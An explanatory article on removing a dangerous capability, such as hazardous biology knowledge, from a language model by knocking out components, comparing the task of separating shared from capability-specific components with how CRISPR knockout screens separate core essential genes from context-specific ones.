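# Telling shared components from capability-specific ones before removing a capability from a neural network

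## What it means to remove one capability, and why shared components get in the way

Removing a capability from a neural network means changing a trained network so that it loses one ability and keeps the rest. One way to do this is to find the parts of the network on which the ability depends and disable them. The ability is usually dangerous. For example, a language model, which is a network trained to predict text, learns facts about pathogens and toxins along with the rest of biology. A developer who publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) cannot recall them, so the developer needs to delete such knowledge before release. This is difficult because training determines what each part of the network does, and it leaves many parts serving several abilities at once.

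Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried this kind of removal on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight language model. They added new parts to the model, trained it so that much of its hazardous biology knowledge moved into them, and then deleted them. A separate cleanup step dealt with the hazardous knowledge that remained in the rest of the model. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, the cleaned model scored 80.8% with the new parts and 32.4% without them. Random guessing would score 25%. The deletion lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam across many school and university subjects, by 2.9 points. The whole procedure lowered it by 5.2 points relative to the original model.

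Switching off the existing parts that the model used most for biology text would have been simpler than the training. Jin and colleagues decided against zeroing those parts because it would severely damage the model's general ability. The model also relied on them a good deal for ordinary text, even though it used them more often for biology text.

The target capability is the ability to be removed, and the retained capabilities are everything the network should still be able to do afterwards. Someone has to draw the line between them in advance. Across the three models that Jin and colleagues tested, ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions but account for 57–75% of the fall in the score. Whether that loss is collateral damage depends on whether ordinary college biology was among the retained capabilities.

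### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in. If $x_0$ is the vector with which a token starts, the vector at the end is a plain sum:

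$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{attention heads}} h_i + \sum_{\text{MLP blocks}} m_j$$

Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head selects which tokens to draw on, reads information from their streams and writes it into the current token's stream. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and each adds its own term to the sum.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one token at a time and contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds that number times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

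Some models replace the single MLP block in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few of them for any given token. This is a mixture-of-experts layer. A small router scores every expert for the token's vector $x$, keeps the $K$ with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } K} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i$ is an expert and $g_i$ is the weight the router gives it. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 40 such layers, each with 256 experts, and the router picks eight per token. The new parts in the opening example were eight extra experts per layer.

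A component is any part of a network that a researcher can disable on its own, such as an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron, an expert or a single weight. The term also covers learned features, which are patterns of activity in the network that a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, has learned to identify. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce some behaviour. This definition follows *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which treats the model as a graph and a circuit as the part of the graph responsible for one task.

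### Knocking a component out

A knockout, or ablation, disables a component to see what stops working. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero, which deletes one term from the sum above. *Interpretability in the Wild* found that zeroing gave noisy results, so it instead replaced the output with its average over a reference set of texts. This keeps what the component contributes regardless of input and removes only what varies from text to text.

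The damage to a task $T$ from knocking out component $c$ is the accuracy lost:

$$D_T(c) = \text{Acc}_T(\text{model}) - \text{Acc}_T(\text{model without } c)$$

One value of $D$ says little, since a component may matter for biology questions only because it matters for reading English. The useful object is the whole row of values for a component, one for each of many tasks, and that row sorts components into three classes. A shared component does large damage on most tasks, related or not. A specific component damages the target capability and little else. A dispensable component does little damage anywhere, at least when it is the only one missing. (Some components look dispensable only because a backup takes over, a complication that needs knockouts in pairs.)

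Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found clear examples of both capability-specific and shared components in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Knocking out the five heads that mattered most for mathematics lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, by 40.6 points and the average of four general benchmarks by 1.0. Knocking out one head in the second layer lowered scores by 81.3 points in mathematics, 63.4 in programming and 37.9 on the general benchmarks. It left the model's ability to swear and rhyme unchanged, which is why the definition of a shared component says "most tasks" rather than "all".

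Many components can be removed with little effect. Jin and colleagues deleted eight randomly chosen original experts from every layer of another model, Intern-S2. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 79.4% to 78.9%, and MMLU fell by less than a point.

A small experiment in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found all three classes. It suppressed, one at a time, learned features that were active on a single WMDP-Bio question. Suppressing some randomly chosen features didn't change the answer, while suppressing others removed the knowledge but had large side effects. Only suppressing features related to biology removed the knowledge without those side effects.

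Capability-specific heads depend on shared components that process the question and produce the answer. When Bair and colleagues kept the mathematics heads and knocked out most of the others, the model did mathematics badly. To break a capability, it is enough to remove something it needs, so the shared part of its circuit can stay.

Some capabilities have more components of their own than others. *SCALPEL* (2026) reports attempts to remove 24 abilities from a small Llama model by editing its weights. Removing translation cut accuracy on that task from 82.5% to 57.5% and left perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, at about 11. Removing "language generation" cut accuracy by a similar amount but raised perplexity from 11 to 51. An ability that broad may have hardly any components of its own. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*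 (2026), deleting the weights behind harmful answers only slightly reduced the model's usefulness, while deleting those behind factual knowledge also reduced its capacity to produce harmful answers, roughly in proportion. Programming seems to be among the more separable abilities. In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026), disabling one set of weights sharply lowered coding scores, while accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning stayed within a few points and perplexity less than doubled.

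### Two ways to sort wrongly

Removing a shared component that was mistaken for a capability-specific one damages the other capabilities that rely on it. After Bair and colleagues zeroed the second-layer head in Llama-3.1-8B, the model often answered word problems by repeating one sentence of its own reasoning, and it answered every task in one programming test with the same function for checking whether a number is prime. Milder damage is easy to miss if nobody tests the affected ability.

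The opposite mistake, sparing a capability-specific component, leaves the capability in place. In the Qwen example, deleting the new experts without cleanup left the model at 62.9% on WMDP-Bio, far above guessing. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the original experts, which still held some hazardous knowledge, and to attention and other parts that their training never updated. This mistake is also harder to detect, because a test score can fall while the knowledge stays. Shone and Dunlap examined published models whose makers had tried to erase hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

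In two smaller Llama models, Bair and colleagues found a head whose knockout reduced WMDP scores to chance. Scores on MMLU, which has the same multiple-choice format, also fell to chance, while those on other language benchmarks held up. The head seems to help the model answer multiple-choice knowledge questions on any subject, although the WMDP result alone would have suggested that it stored hazardous knowledge. Removing it would damage a harmless skill and quite possibly leave the hazardous facts available to anyone who asked in a different format.

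A stricter rule for classifying a component as capability-specific protects the retained capabilities but leaves more of the target capability in place. A looser rule does the reverse. If the model's weights are about to be made public, leaving some of the target capability in place is probably the worse error. A developer who notices broad damage before release can restore the component, but cannot remove dangerous knowledge discovered after release.

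### The same problem in genetics

Geneticists were sorting genes by what breaks without them long before anyone did this with the components of neural networks. A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for a product, usually a protein. Nearly all cells in a body carry the same genes, and a liver cell differs from a nerve cell mainly in which ones it uses. To learn what a gene does, geneticists disable it and see what fails, which is the original meaning of "knockout". For cells grown in a dish, the usual measure is fitness, which is how well the altered cells survive and multiply compared with unaltered ones. A gene is essential if the cells cannot survive and multiply without it.

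Whether a gene is essential depends on the circumstances. Cacheiro and Smedley (2023), in *Essential genes*, point out that a gene can be essential in one line of laboratory cells and not in another. The share of essential genes also depends on whether cells or a whole animal must survive. About 8–10% of human protein-coding genes are essential in cells grown in a dish, while 35% of the genes tested in mice are essential for the whole animal to develop and survive. Geneticists therefore separate core essential genes, which nearly every cell type needs in order to grow, from context-specific ones, which only some cell types or conditions need. They tell the two apart using large knockout screens and statistical methods designed for them.

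The older term "housekeeping gene" means a gene that nearly every cell type keeps switched on for basic upkeep. A gene that is active everywhere is often needed everywhere, but not always. Likewise, counting how often a router picks an expert measures how active that expert is, but only a knockout measures how much the network needs it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review early knockout studies in which some heads with very high attention weights could be removed with almost no effect, while some inconspicuous heads proved critical.

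| In genetics | In a network |
|---|---|
| Gene | Component |
| Gene knockout | Setting a component's output to zero or to its average |
| Cell type or growth condition | Task |
| Fitness | Score on a task |
| Housekeeping gene, core essential gene | Shared component |
| Context-specific essential gene | Specific component |
| Gene that cells can lose without visible harm | Dispensable component |
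| Two genes of which a cell can lose either but not both (synthetic lethality) | A component and its backup |

### Where the comparison is weak

Unlike a gene, which has a physical boundary, a network component has boundaries that are partly the researcher's choice, and the choice affects the result. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, first from whole heads and MLP blocks and then from single neurons. With heads and MLP blocks, knocking out a task's own circuit hurt that task only 0.7 to 5.4 points more than knocking out another task's circuit did. With neurons, the difference was 27 to 29 points. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example, so a list of "the neurons for this task" would leave out most of the neurons used in a typical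 answer.

Even a small component may have more than one job. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) restates the usual view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. Others now dispute how common this is. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for neurons with unrelated jobs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or less of the sampled cases.

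A neuron can get in the way of removal even if it never contributes two concepts at the same moment. One of Shone and Dunlap's examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Knocking out that neuron to remove hacking knowledge would also remove some of the model's knowledge of the Bible. As reported in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neurons have one main job counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, so zeroing a whole neuron can remove two jobs even when each sign has only one.

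In other respects, knockouts are easier in networks than in cells. A gene-editing tool can miss its target in some cells or cut the DNA in the wrong place, whereas a network knockout changes exactly the numbers it is meant to change. It also takes little compute, so it can be repeated many times. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) drew on more than 50,000 attention-head knockouts across 34 transformers. A network knockout can also be reversed. When Jin and colleagues put the deleted experts back into the Qwen model, its WMDP-Bio score rose from 32.4% back to 80.8%. But the effects of a knockout are not confined to its target. Every later layer reads from the same residual stream, so removing one term changes the input to all of them, and some of the resulting damage may come from later components receiving inputs unlike any in training.

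## How gene knockout screens separate housekeeping genes from context-specific ones

To distinguish genes that every cell needs from genes that only some cells need, geneticists knock out nearly every gene in one type of cell, repeat the experiment in many other types and compare the results. Growing a separate dish for each of 18,000 knockouts would take far too much work, so they put all the knockouts into one mixed population of cells, an experiment called a pooled screen.

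### A pooled CRISPR screen, step by step

Most pooled screens now use CRISPR-Cas9. Cas9 is a protein that cuts DNA, and a short RNA molecule called the guide directs it to the place in the genome that matches the guide's sequence. The cell repairs the cut but often adds or drops a few letters of DNA, which usually disables the gene. To target another gene, a researcher only has to change the guide.

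Hart, Tong and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation and Design of Genome-Wide CRISPR/SpCas9 Knockout Screens*, describe a typical screen. Their collection of guides, or library, contains 71,090 guides, with up to four for each of 18,053 genes. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Pack each guide into a virus that inserts the guide's sequence, together with the gene for Cas9, into the DNA of any cell it infects.
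2. Infect 50 million cells with about 0.3 viruses per cell and kill the uninfected cells with a drug. If the viruses land at random, about 86% of the infected cells receive exactly one guide, and so one knockout.
3. Keep 15 million of the surviving cells, or about 200 per guide, and store a second sample as the starting point. With far fewer cells per guide, some guides would disappear by chance.
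4. Let the cells grow for 18 days, which is about 15 doublings, and carry 15 million of them over to fresh dishes every few days.
5. Sequence the guides in the final population and count them. Each cell's descendants inherit its guide, so the guide doubles as a barcode for the knockout.

The result for each guide is a log fold change. After scaling both samples to the same total number of reads, it is

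$$\text{LFC} = \log_2 \frac{\text{reads of the guide at the end}}{\text{reads of the guide at the start}}$$

Cells with a harmless knockout grow as fast as the rest of the population, so the log2 fold change (LFC) of their guide stays near zero. Cells that have lost an essential gene die or stop dividing, so their guide makes up a shrinking share of the mixture. A guide that falls from 200 reads to 50 has an LFC of −2.

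Screens need several guides per gene because some guides fail to cut and others cut the wrong place. Hart and Moffat (2016), in *BAGEL*, found that many guides aimed at known essential genes hardly dropped out. To see how many guides are needed, the 2017 study reanalysed screens with ten guides per gene, using random subsets of two to seven. The first four guides gave most of the gain in essential genes detected, and each further guide added less than 5% more. A second replicate of the whole screen added 9–14% more genes, and a third added less than 5%.

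A screen also needs controls that show what an LFC looks like when no important gene is lost. Guides against nonessential genes are a better baseline than non-targeting guides, which match nothing in the genome, because cutting DNA slows a cell's growth slightly even when the cut lands in a gene the cell doesn't use. In the screens that Hart and colleagues examined, cells with non-targeting guides appeared to grow a little faster than cells with guides against nonessential genes. Using guides that also cut DNA as the baseline separates the effect of losing a gene from the effect of the cut.

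### Reference genes and the Bayes factor

To turn these numbers into a list of essential genes, researchers need a cutoff, and to judge the cutoff they need some genes whose status is already known. Hart, Brown and colleagues (2014) built the first such reference sets for human cells in *Measuring error rates in genomic perturbation screens*. Their screens covered 72 lines of breast, pancreatic and ovarian cancer cells. They used RNA interference, an older method in which short "hairpin" molecules reduce a gene's activity without destroying the gene. These pooled screens work the same way, with hairpins in place of guides.

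To find the essential set, the team used singular value decomposition to identify the main pattern of variation among about 78,000 hairpins in 34 of the 72 screens. This pattern explained about 42% of the variance and consisted of hairpins that dropped out consistently across screens. Hairpins for 179 genes followed it strongly. The team kept the 148 of these genes that were also active at a steady level in 17 cell lines and 16 healthy tissues from other studies.

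A nonessential set is harder to justify because nobody can test a gene in every circumstance. Hart and colleagues chose 927 genes that are switched off, or nearly so, in at least 15 of the 16 tissues and 16 of the 17 cell lines, since a cell is unlikely to need a gene it does not use. A few of these genes may be essential in some circumstances, but too few to distort the average.

The two sets give two distributions of log fold change, one for essential genes and one for nonessential genes. For any other gene $g$, the Bayes factor measures which distribution its own values fit better:

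$$\log_2 \text{BF}_g = \sum_i \Big[\log_2 \Pr(\text{LFC}_i \mid \text{essential}) - \log_2 \Pr(\text{LFC}_i \mid \text{nonessential})\Big]$$

The method sums the scores of all the gene's hairpins or guides. Suppose three guides each show a drop that is eight times as common among essential genes as among nonessential ones. Each adds 3 to the total. If a fourth guide failed to cut and shows a value four times as common among nonessential genes, it subtracts 2. The total is still 7, so one failed guide does not keep the method from detecting an essential gene. The method also caps how much any single fold change can count, so that one extreme value does not decide the result.

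A positive score means the data favour "essential", but because most genes are not essential, a gene with a low positive score is still probably not essential. If about one gene in ten is essential in a given cell line, a log score of 3 gives only even odds. The 2017 study used a stricter threshold of 6, which gives a probability of about 90%.

Half of each reference set is kept out of the calculation and used as a test. Precision is the share of reference genes called essential that are essential, and recall is the share of essential reference genes that the screen finds. The F-measure combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. Of the 68 screens scored this way in the 2014 study, 48 reached an F-measure of 0.75, and the team discarded the other 20. A few of the screens had performed very badly, which could not be seen from the list of hits alone.

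### Why a gene found in only a few screens is usually an error

Across the 48 good screens, 4,451 genes had a positive score at least once. Only 291 did so in at least 24 screens, and these became the "core essentials". Most of the remaining 4,160 were probably mistakes. Hart and colleagues showed this by keeping a running count of the different genes scored as essential as they added each screen. With perfect screens, the count would level off once every essential gene had turned up. The real count slowed but kept rising, as it would if each new screen added new errors.

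The team then simulated 36 screens, varying the number of truly essential genes and the error rate. The closest match to the real curve had 1,025 essential genes and a false discovery rate of 15%, meaning that 15% of the genes called essential in a screen were not. Models with roughly 850 to 1,175 essential genes fitted nearly as well. The reference sets gave a similar average false discovery rate of 13.8%.

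These figures show why a gene that very few screens call essential is suspect. The average screen called 606 of 15,687 genes essential. If 15% of those calls were false, each screen made about 91 errors among more than 14,600 nonessential genes. If the errors fall at random, 12 screens will wrongly pick out about 1,020 nonessential genes once, about 35 twice and perhaps one three times. Each screen's 515 or so correct calls cover half of the 1,025 essential genes, so an essential gene should appear in about six of the 12 screens, and only about three of the 1,025 should appear just once. In the real data, 945 genes appeared in exactly one of the 12 best screens, which is close to the number expected from false calls.

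Some errors recur across screens because all the screens used the same hairpins, and a hairpin that silences the wrong gene can do so every time. By treating every new gene in the later screens as an error, the team estimated that 6–11% of the 823 genes found in at least three of the 12 best screens were false positives, far more than random errors would produce.

The estimate is probably too high, because some of the rare hits are real. CDK4 and FOXA1 are well-known cancer genes that matter in particular subtypes of breast cancer, but neither was essential in any of the 12 best screens. Across all 48 screens, each gene scored above 20 in four cell lines, all of them breast cancers of the relevant subtypes. A context-specific gene should show strong evidence in a few related cell lines, whereas errors tend to be weak and to turn up in unrelated ones.

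CRISPR screens later changed both the estimated number of essential genes and the list of core ones. Hart and Moffat found about 2,000 essential genes per cell line at a false discovery rate of 5%, twice the earlier estimate for all the lines together. The core list had grown to 360 genes when the 2014 team added a second collection of RNA interference screens. In 2017, Hart and colleagues rebuilt the list from 12 CRISPR screens. The new list had 684 genes, only 183 of them from the old one. Some of the genes that were dropped were hard to target with CRISPR, but 131 had been properly tested in all 12 screens, and 26 of those were not essential in any. A gene that appears essential in half of all screens can still be a false positive if the screens share a faulty reagent.

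### Choosing the cutoff: the Adaptive Daisy Model

In the 2014 study's daisy model, each petal is the set of genes essential in one cell type. The petals overlap to varying degrees, and all of them share the centre, which holds the core essential genes. It is hard to decide how many petals a gene must belong to before it counts as core. Requiring all of them is too strict, because every screen misses some essential genes. In a data set of 855 cancer cell lines, only 343 genes scored as essential in every line, and they included just 24% of a set of known housekeeping genes. Looser cutoffs, such as half of the lines or three out of five, are arbitrary.

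The Adaptive Daisy Model (ADaM) derives the cutoff from the data. Vinceti, Karakoc and colleagues (2021), in *CoRe*, describe it as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each gene and a column for each cell line. Enter 1 where the line needs the gene and 0 where it does not.
2. For every possible cutoff $n$, list the genes that at least $n$ lines need.
3. Compute the recall, which is the share of known core essential genes on that list.
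4. Shuffle the table many times and see how long the list would be by chance. Take the logarithm of the real length divided by the average shuffled length.
5. Choose the cutoff $n^*$ at which the two measures balance.

As $n$ rises, recall falls because the stricter rule misses more of the known genes, but the excess over chance grows because a gene is very unlikely to have many 1s by accident.

In a hypothetical screen of 1,000 genes in five cell lines, each line needs 100 genes, and 20 core essential genes are known in advance.

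| Cutoff $n$ | Genes needed by at least $n$ lines | Expected by chance | Log₁₀ of the ratio | Known core genes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 227 | 410 | −0.26 | 20 of 20 |
| 2 | 87 | 81 | 0.03 | 20 of 20 |
| 3 | 71 | 8.6 | 0.92 | 19 of 20 |
| 4 | 65 | 0.46 | 2.15 | 16 of 20 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.01 | 3.70 | 10 of 20 |

At a cutoff of two cell lines, the list is barely longer than expected by chance, so it is almost no use for identifying core genes. At five, it misses half of the known core genes. When excess over chance and recall are both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they are nearly equal at $n = 4$, at 0.61 and 0.60. The method therefore uses a cutoff of four, which labels 65 genes core essential. The table alone is not enough to determine whether the 140 genes that only one line needs are context-specific or errors.

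When there are hundreds of cell lines, ADaM runs twice. It first finds the core genes of each tissue, such as lung or skin, and then applies the same procedure across tissues to set the minimum number in which a gene must be core to count as core overall. This prevents a tissue with many cell lines from having more influence than one with few.

### Looking at the cells that need a gene least

ADaM reduces each result to a yes or a no. The Fitness Percentile method (FiPer), also described by Vinceti and colleagues, keeps the strength of each effect and needs no list of known core genes. It assumes that losing a core gene should have a strong effect even on the cells that depend on it least.

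In each cell line, the method ranks all genes by how much damage their loss does, with the most damaging first. For each gene, it then sorts the cell lines from most to least dependent and takes the gene's rank in the line 90% of the way down the list as its score. Most genes score either low or high, and the method sets its cutoff between the two groups, where scores are least common. Three other versions instead use the gene's average rank in the least dependent lines, the slope of its ranks plotted across all the sorted lines, or the area under that curve.

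Suppose one gene ranks between 20th and 60th in each of ten cell lines, while another ranks in the top five in eight lines and about 9,000th in the other two. Simply counting the lines that depend on each gene might well put both in the core. FiPer selects only the first, even though the second is more important to most of the lines.

On the 855 cell lines, ADaM named 1,075 core genes, and the versions of FiPer named between 1,424 and 1,987. ADaM recovered 29% of an independent set of known housekeeping genes and wrongly included 1.5% of the genes that should not be core. The median figures for FiPer were 47% and 4%. Vinceti and colleagues recommend ADaM for compiling a reliable list of core genes and FiPer for finding drug targets, because a drug aimed at a missed core gene could poison healthy cells. A developer who wants to avoid deleting shared components from a network has a similar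 reason to prefer the longer list.

### "Common essential" and "strongly selective"

The largest collection of these screens is the Cancer Dependency Map (DepMap), which the Broad Institute and the Wellcome Sanger Institute are building to find out which genes each kind of cancer cell needs. Its release for the third quarter of 2026 added 150 genome-wide CRISPR screens. The DepMap website uses two labels for genes.

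"Common essential" here refers to genes that meet the rule about the least dependent cells. In *Agreement between two large pan-cancer CRISPR-Cas9 gene dependency data sets*, Dempster, Pacini and colleagues (2019) applied this rule to 147 cell lines that the Broad and Sanger institutes had screened separately. In both data sets, 1,031 genes qualified as common essential. Another 397 qualified only in the Broad data, and 260 only in the Sanger data.

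"Strongly selective" describes the shape of a gene's scores across cell lines. If a gene matters about equally everywhere, its scores form a bell curve. If a minority of lines depend on it heavily, the curve has a long tail on one side. A likelihood ratio test measures how much better a skewed curve fits the scores than a normal one:

$$\text{LRT} = 2\,\big[\ln L_{\text{skewed}} - \ln L_{\text{normal}}\big]$$

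Here $L$ is the probability of the observed scores under the best-fitting curve of each kind. The website applies the label when the value exceeds 100, according to a DepMap reply in the forum thread *Some measure of # of selective genes*.

A gene can be labeled both common essential and strongly selective, because the first label depends on the gene's rank and the second on the shape of its score distribution. TRIM37 and CDK11 have both labels. When a user asked in *Some genes have 2 labels; common essential and strongly selective* whether this was a mistake, the reply explained that it was not, since losing such a gene harms nearly all cell lines but harms some much more than the rest.

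A gene can also matter widely and have neither label. Another forum user, pfalnes, noted in *Essential and selective classifications vs scores* that 767 of 1,095 cell lines depended on METTL14, yet it was not labeled "common essential". DepMap replied that the label reflects how consistent a dependency is across cell lines more than how strong it is. Nearly a third of the lines did not depend on METTL14, so the gene ranked too low in its least dependent lines to qualify. It was close to the cutoff, however, and met it in an internal version of the data.

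Whether a gene is classed as housekeeping or context-specific can depend on the experiment. Dempster and colleagues found that HSPA5 was a common dependency in the Broad data and a strongly selective one in the Sanger data, although the cell lines were the same. They traced most of the systematic disagreement between the data sets to differences in the guide libraries and in how long the institutes let the cells grow.

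### When the cut does the damage

Cancer cells often carry extra copies of some stretches of DNA. A guide aimed at a gene in such a stretch cuts every copy, and the many breaks can stop the cell from dividing even if it doesn't need the gene. An unimportant gene can therefore look essential, and it can also look context-specific, because the extra copies are often typical of one kind of cancer. Breast tumours, for example, often have extra copies of one arm of chromosome 8, so unimportant genes there can be mistaken for genes that breast cancers need.

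DepMap first corrected for this with an algorithm called CERES, which estimates how strongly each cell line reacts to additional cuts and separates that reaction from the effect of losing the gene. Dempster, Boyle and colleagues (2021), in *Chronos*, found that this correction worsens the bias for essential genes. When a cell has many copies of an essential gene, Cas9 is less likely to destroy them all, so the gene looks less important. Their algorithm, also called Chronos, lets the correction depend on the number of copies and the gene's average effect. How the extra copies arose may also matter. *Structural rearrangements generate cell-specific, gene-independent CRISPR-Cas9 loss of fitness effects* describes a correction that allows for cases in which the extra cuts from duplicating a whole chromosome cause no artefact.

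CERES also had a weakness in how it estimates which guides are effective. When one guide out of four showed a strong effect, it tended to rely on that one and discount the others. For example, most cell lines do not use the gene TCEAL7, but a single guide against it dropped out, apparently because it was cutting somewhere else, and CERES scored the gene as essential. Chronos, which has to treat at least two guides per gene as effective, correctly estimated almost no effect.

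### Essential genes that a screen misses

A knockout can fail without anyone noticing. Even when Cas9 cuts the right gene, about 20% of the resulting insertions and deletions leave the rest of the gene readable, and the protein may still work. Chronos builds this into a model of how the cells multiply. If a guide succeeds with probability $p$, the number of cells carrying it after time $t$ is

$$N(t) = N(0)\left(p\,e^{R^{*}t} + (1-p)\,e^{Rt}\right)$$

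where $R$ is the normal growth rate and $R^{*}$ the growth rate without the gene. The effect of losing the gene is $r = R^{*}/R - 1$, which is 0 if growth is unchanged and −1 if it stops.

As Dempster and colleagues point out, a single measurement at the end of a screen can confuse a vital gene with a minor one. If losing a gene stops growth completely but the guide works in only 80% of cells, the other 20% grow normally, and after 15 doublings the guide is at about a fifth of its expected level. A guide that works in every cell, but targets a gene whose loss slows growth by only 15.5%, ends up at the same level. After 20 doublings, the first guide is still at about a fifth, while the second has fallen to about an eighth. Chronos performed 14–31% better with measurements from three late time points than with one.

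Weaker effects generally take longer to detect. Hart and Moffat found that several genes involved in the cell's energy supply showed up only late in their screens, probably because losing them slows growth slightly and the difference builds up over many generations. RNA interference can also miss an essential gene when the cell has extra copies of it, because reducing the gene's activity may still leave enough of its product. Hart and colleagues attributed 15–20% of the core genes that their screens missed to variation in copy number. Neither better guides nor longer screens will reveal a gene whose job a similar gene can take over. Detecting that kind of gene requires knocking out both.

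### A matter of degree and of context

The labels divide genes sharply, but essentiality varies continuously. Because losing a gene can slow a cell without killing it, *shinyDepMap, a tool to identify targetable cancer genes* argues for giving each gene a degree of essentiality instead of a yes or a no. A researcher needs at least two numbers for each gene, how much its loss harms cells on average and how much that harm varies from one kind of cell to another. TRIM37 is high on both. METTL14 has a fairly large average effect but misses both cutoffs.

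Finding that a gene matters only in some cells doesn't show what those cells have in common. To look for an explanation, Sharma, Dincer and colleagues (2020), in *CEN‐tools*, compared each gene's importance with the cells' tissue of origin, mutations and gene activity. Many skin cancers depend on BRAF, which is often mutated in them, and the same cells tend to depend on SOX10. The data linked the need for SOX10 to how active SOX10 itself was in skin cells, rather than to the BRAF mutation. This fits SOX10's normal role in giving those cells their identity.

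Which genes count as core also depends on which cells were screened. The 291 core essentials of 2014 came from screens of three kinds of cancer cells grown in dishes. A gene that all three need could still be unnecessary in a nerve cell, and screening more breast cancer lines would not reveal this. For this reason, DepMap has been widening the range of cells it screens. *A dependency map enhanced with next-generation 3D cancer models* (2026) combines screens of traditional cell lines with screens of newer laboratory models, which represent tumour subtypes and mutations that the older collection lacked.

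## The shared machinery already known in language models

A screen of a language model also needs a reference set of components already known to be shared. Several candidates exist, and engineers found many of them while trying to compress models, when there were a few parts they could not delete. Researchers have knocked out most of these candidates, but using them to calibrate a screen is so far a proposal borrowed from genetics.

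### Attention sinks and massive activations

For each token, an attention head divides its attention among that token and the ones before it, and the shares must add up to 100%. Even when none of these tokens is relevant, the attention has to go somewhere. In most language models, many heads put it on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that sinks are an improvised off switch, because a head that attends to the first token adds little from the rest of the text.

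The first token stands out because its vector contains a few enormous numbers, known as massive activations. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama and Qwen models, one or two early blocks write these numbers into a few fixed positions of the vector. Later blocks can only add to the residual stream, and they typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller at those positions, so the numbers persist. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel them by adding similar numbers with the opposite sign.

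In all seven models tested, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so each early attention layer applies the same transformation to it in every text. This pushes its vector in the direction that the early MLP block amplifies.

Normalisation then turns the token into a sink. Before a block reads a vector $h$ with $d$ entries, the model rescales it:

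$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, of which two equal 1,000 and the rest are about 1. Rescaling reduces the two large entries to about 45 and the others to about 0.045. Without the two large entries, the others would have stayed near 1. Shrinking the smaller entries removes most of what distinguished this token from others, so any other token with the same two large entries ends up with nearly the same vector. That vector hardly changes from text to text, so heads can learn to find it reliably.

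*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) tested this account by removing what the MLP blocks add to the first token in the layers where massive activations arise. The attention sinks disappeared at every depth. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that massive activations emerge abruptly in a single layer. A few models, such as Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, build them up in more than one stage, so knocking out one block may not remove them.

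The heads that attend to a sink are often less important than the block that creates it. Sun and colleagues cite work on "dormant" heads, which attend mostly to sink tokens and appear to be redundant. Some of the high-attention but dispensable heads in Kadem and Zheng's review may be dormant heads. The block that writes the massive activations is a safer choice than these heads for a reference set of shared components.

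### Super weights

In some models, much of this machinery depends on a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in an early MLP block of Llama-7B to zero. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211, and the model produced gibberish. Zeroing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some larger than this one, raised perplexity only to 6.1.

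The super weight multiplies a neuron activation that is already large and writes the result into the residual stream as a massive activation. Zeroing the weight shrank the massive activation by 75%. When Yu and colleagues restored the activation but left the weight at zero, the model regained about 42% of its lost accuracy, so the weight must matter in other ways too. Removing the weight also makes the model favor very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9%.

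Finding a super weight takes one pass of a single text through the model. The last matrix $W$ of an MLP block turns inputs $X$ into outputs $Y$. If one input and one output both spike, a single product must dominate the sum:

$$Y_{ij} \approx X_{ik} W_{jk}$$

The position of the input spike gives $k$ and the position of the output spike gives $j$, which together locate the weight. Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six.

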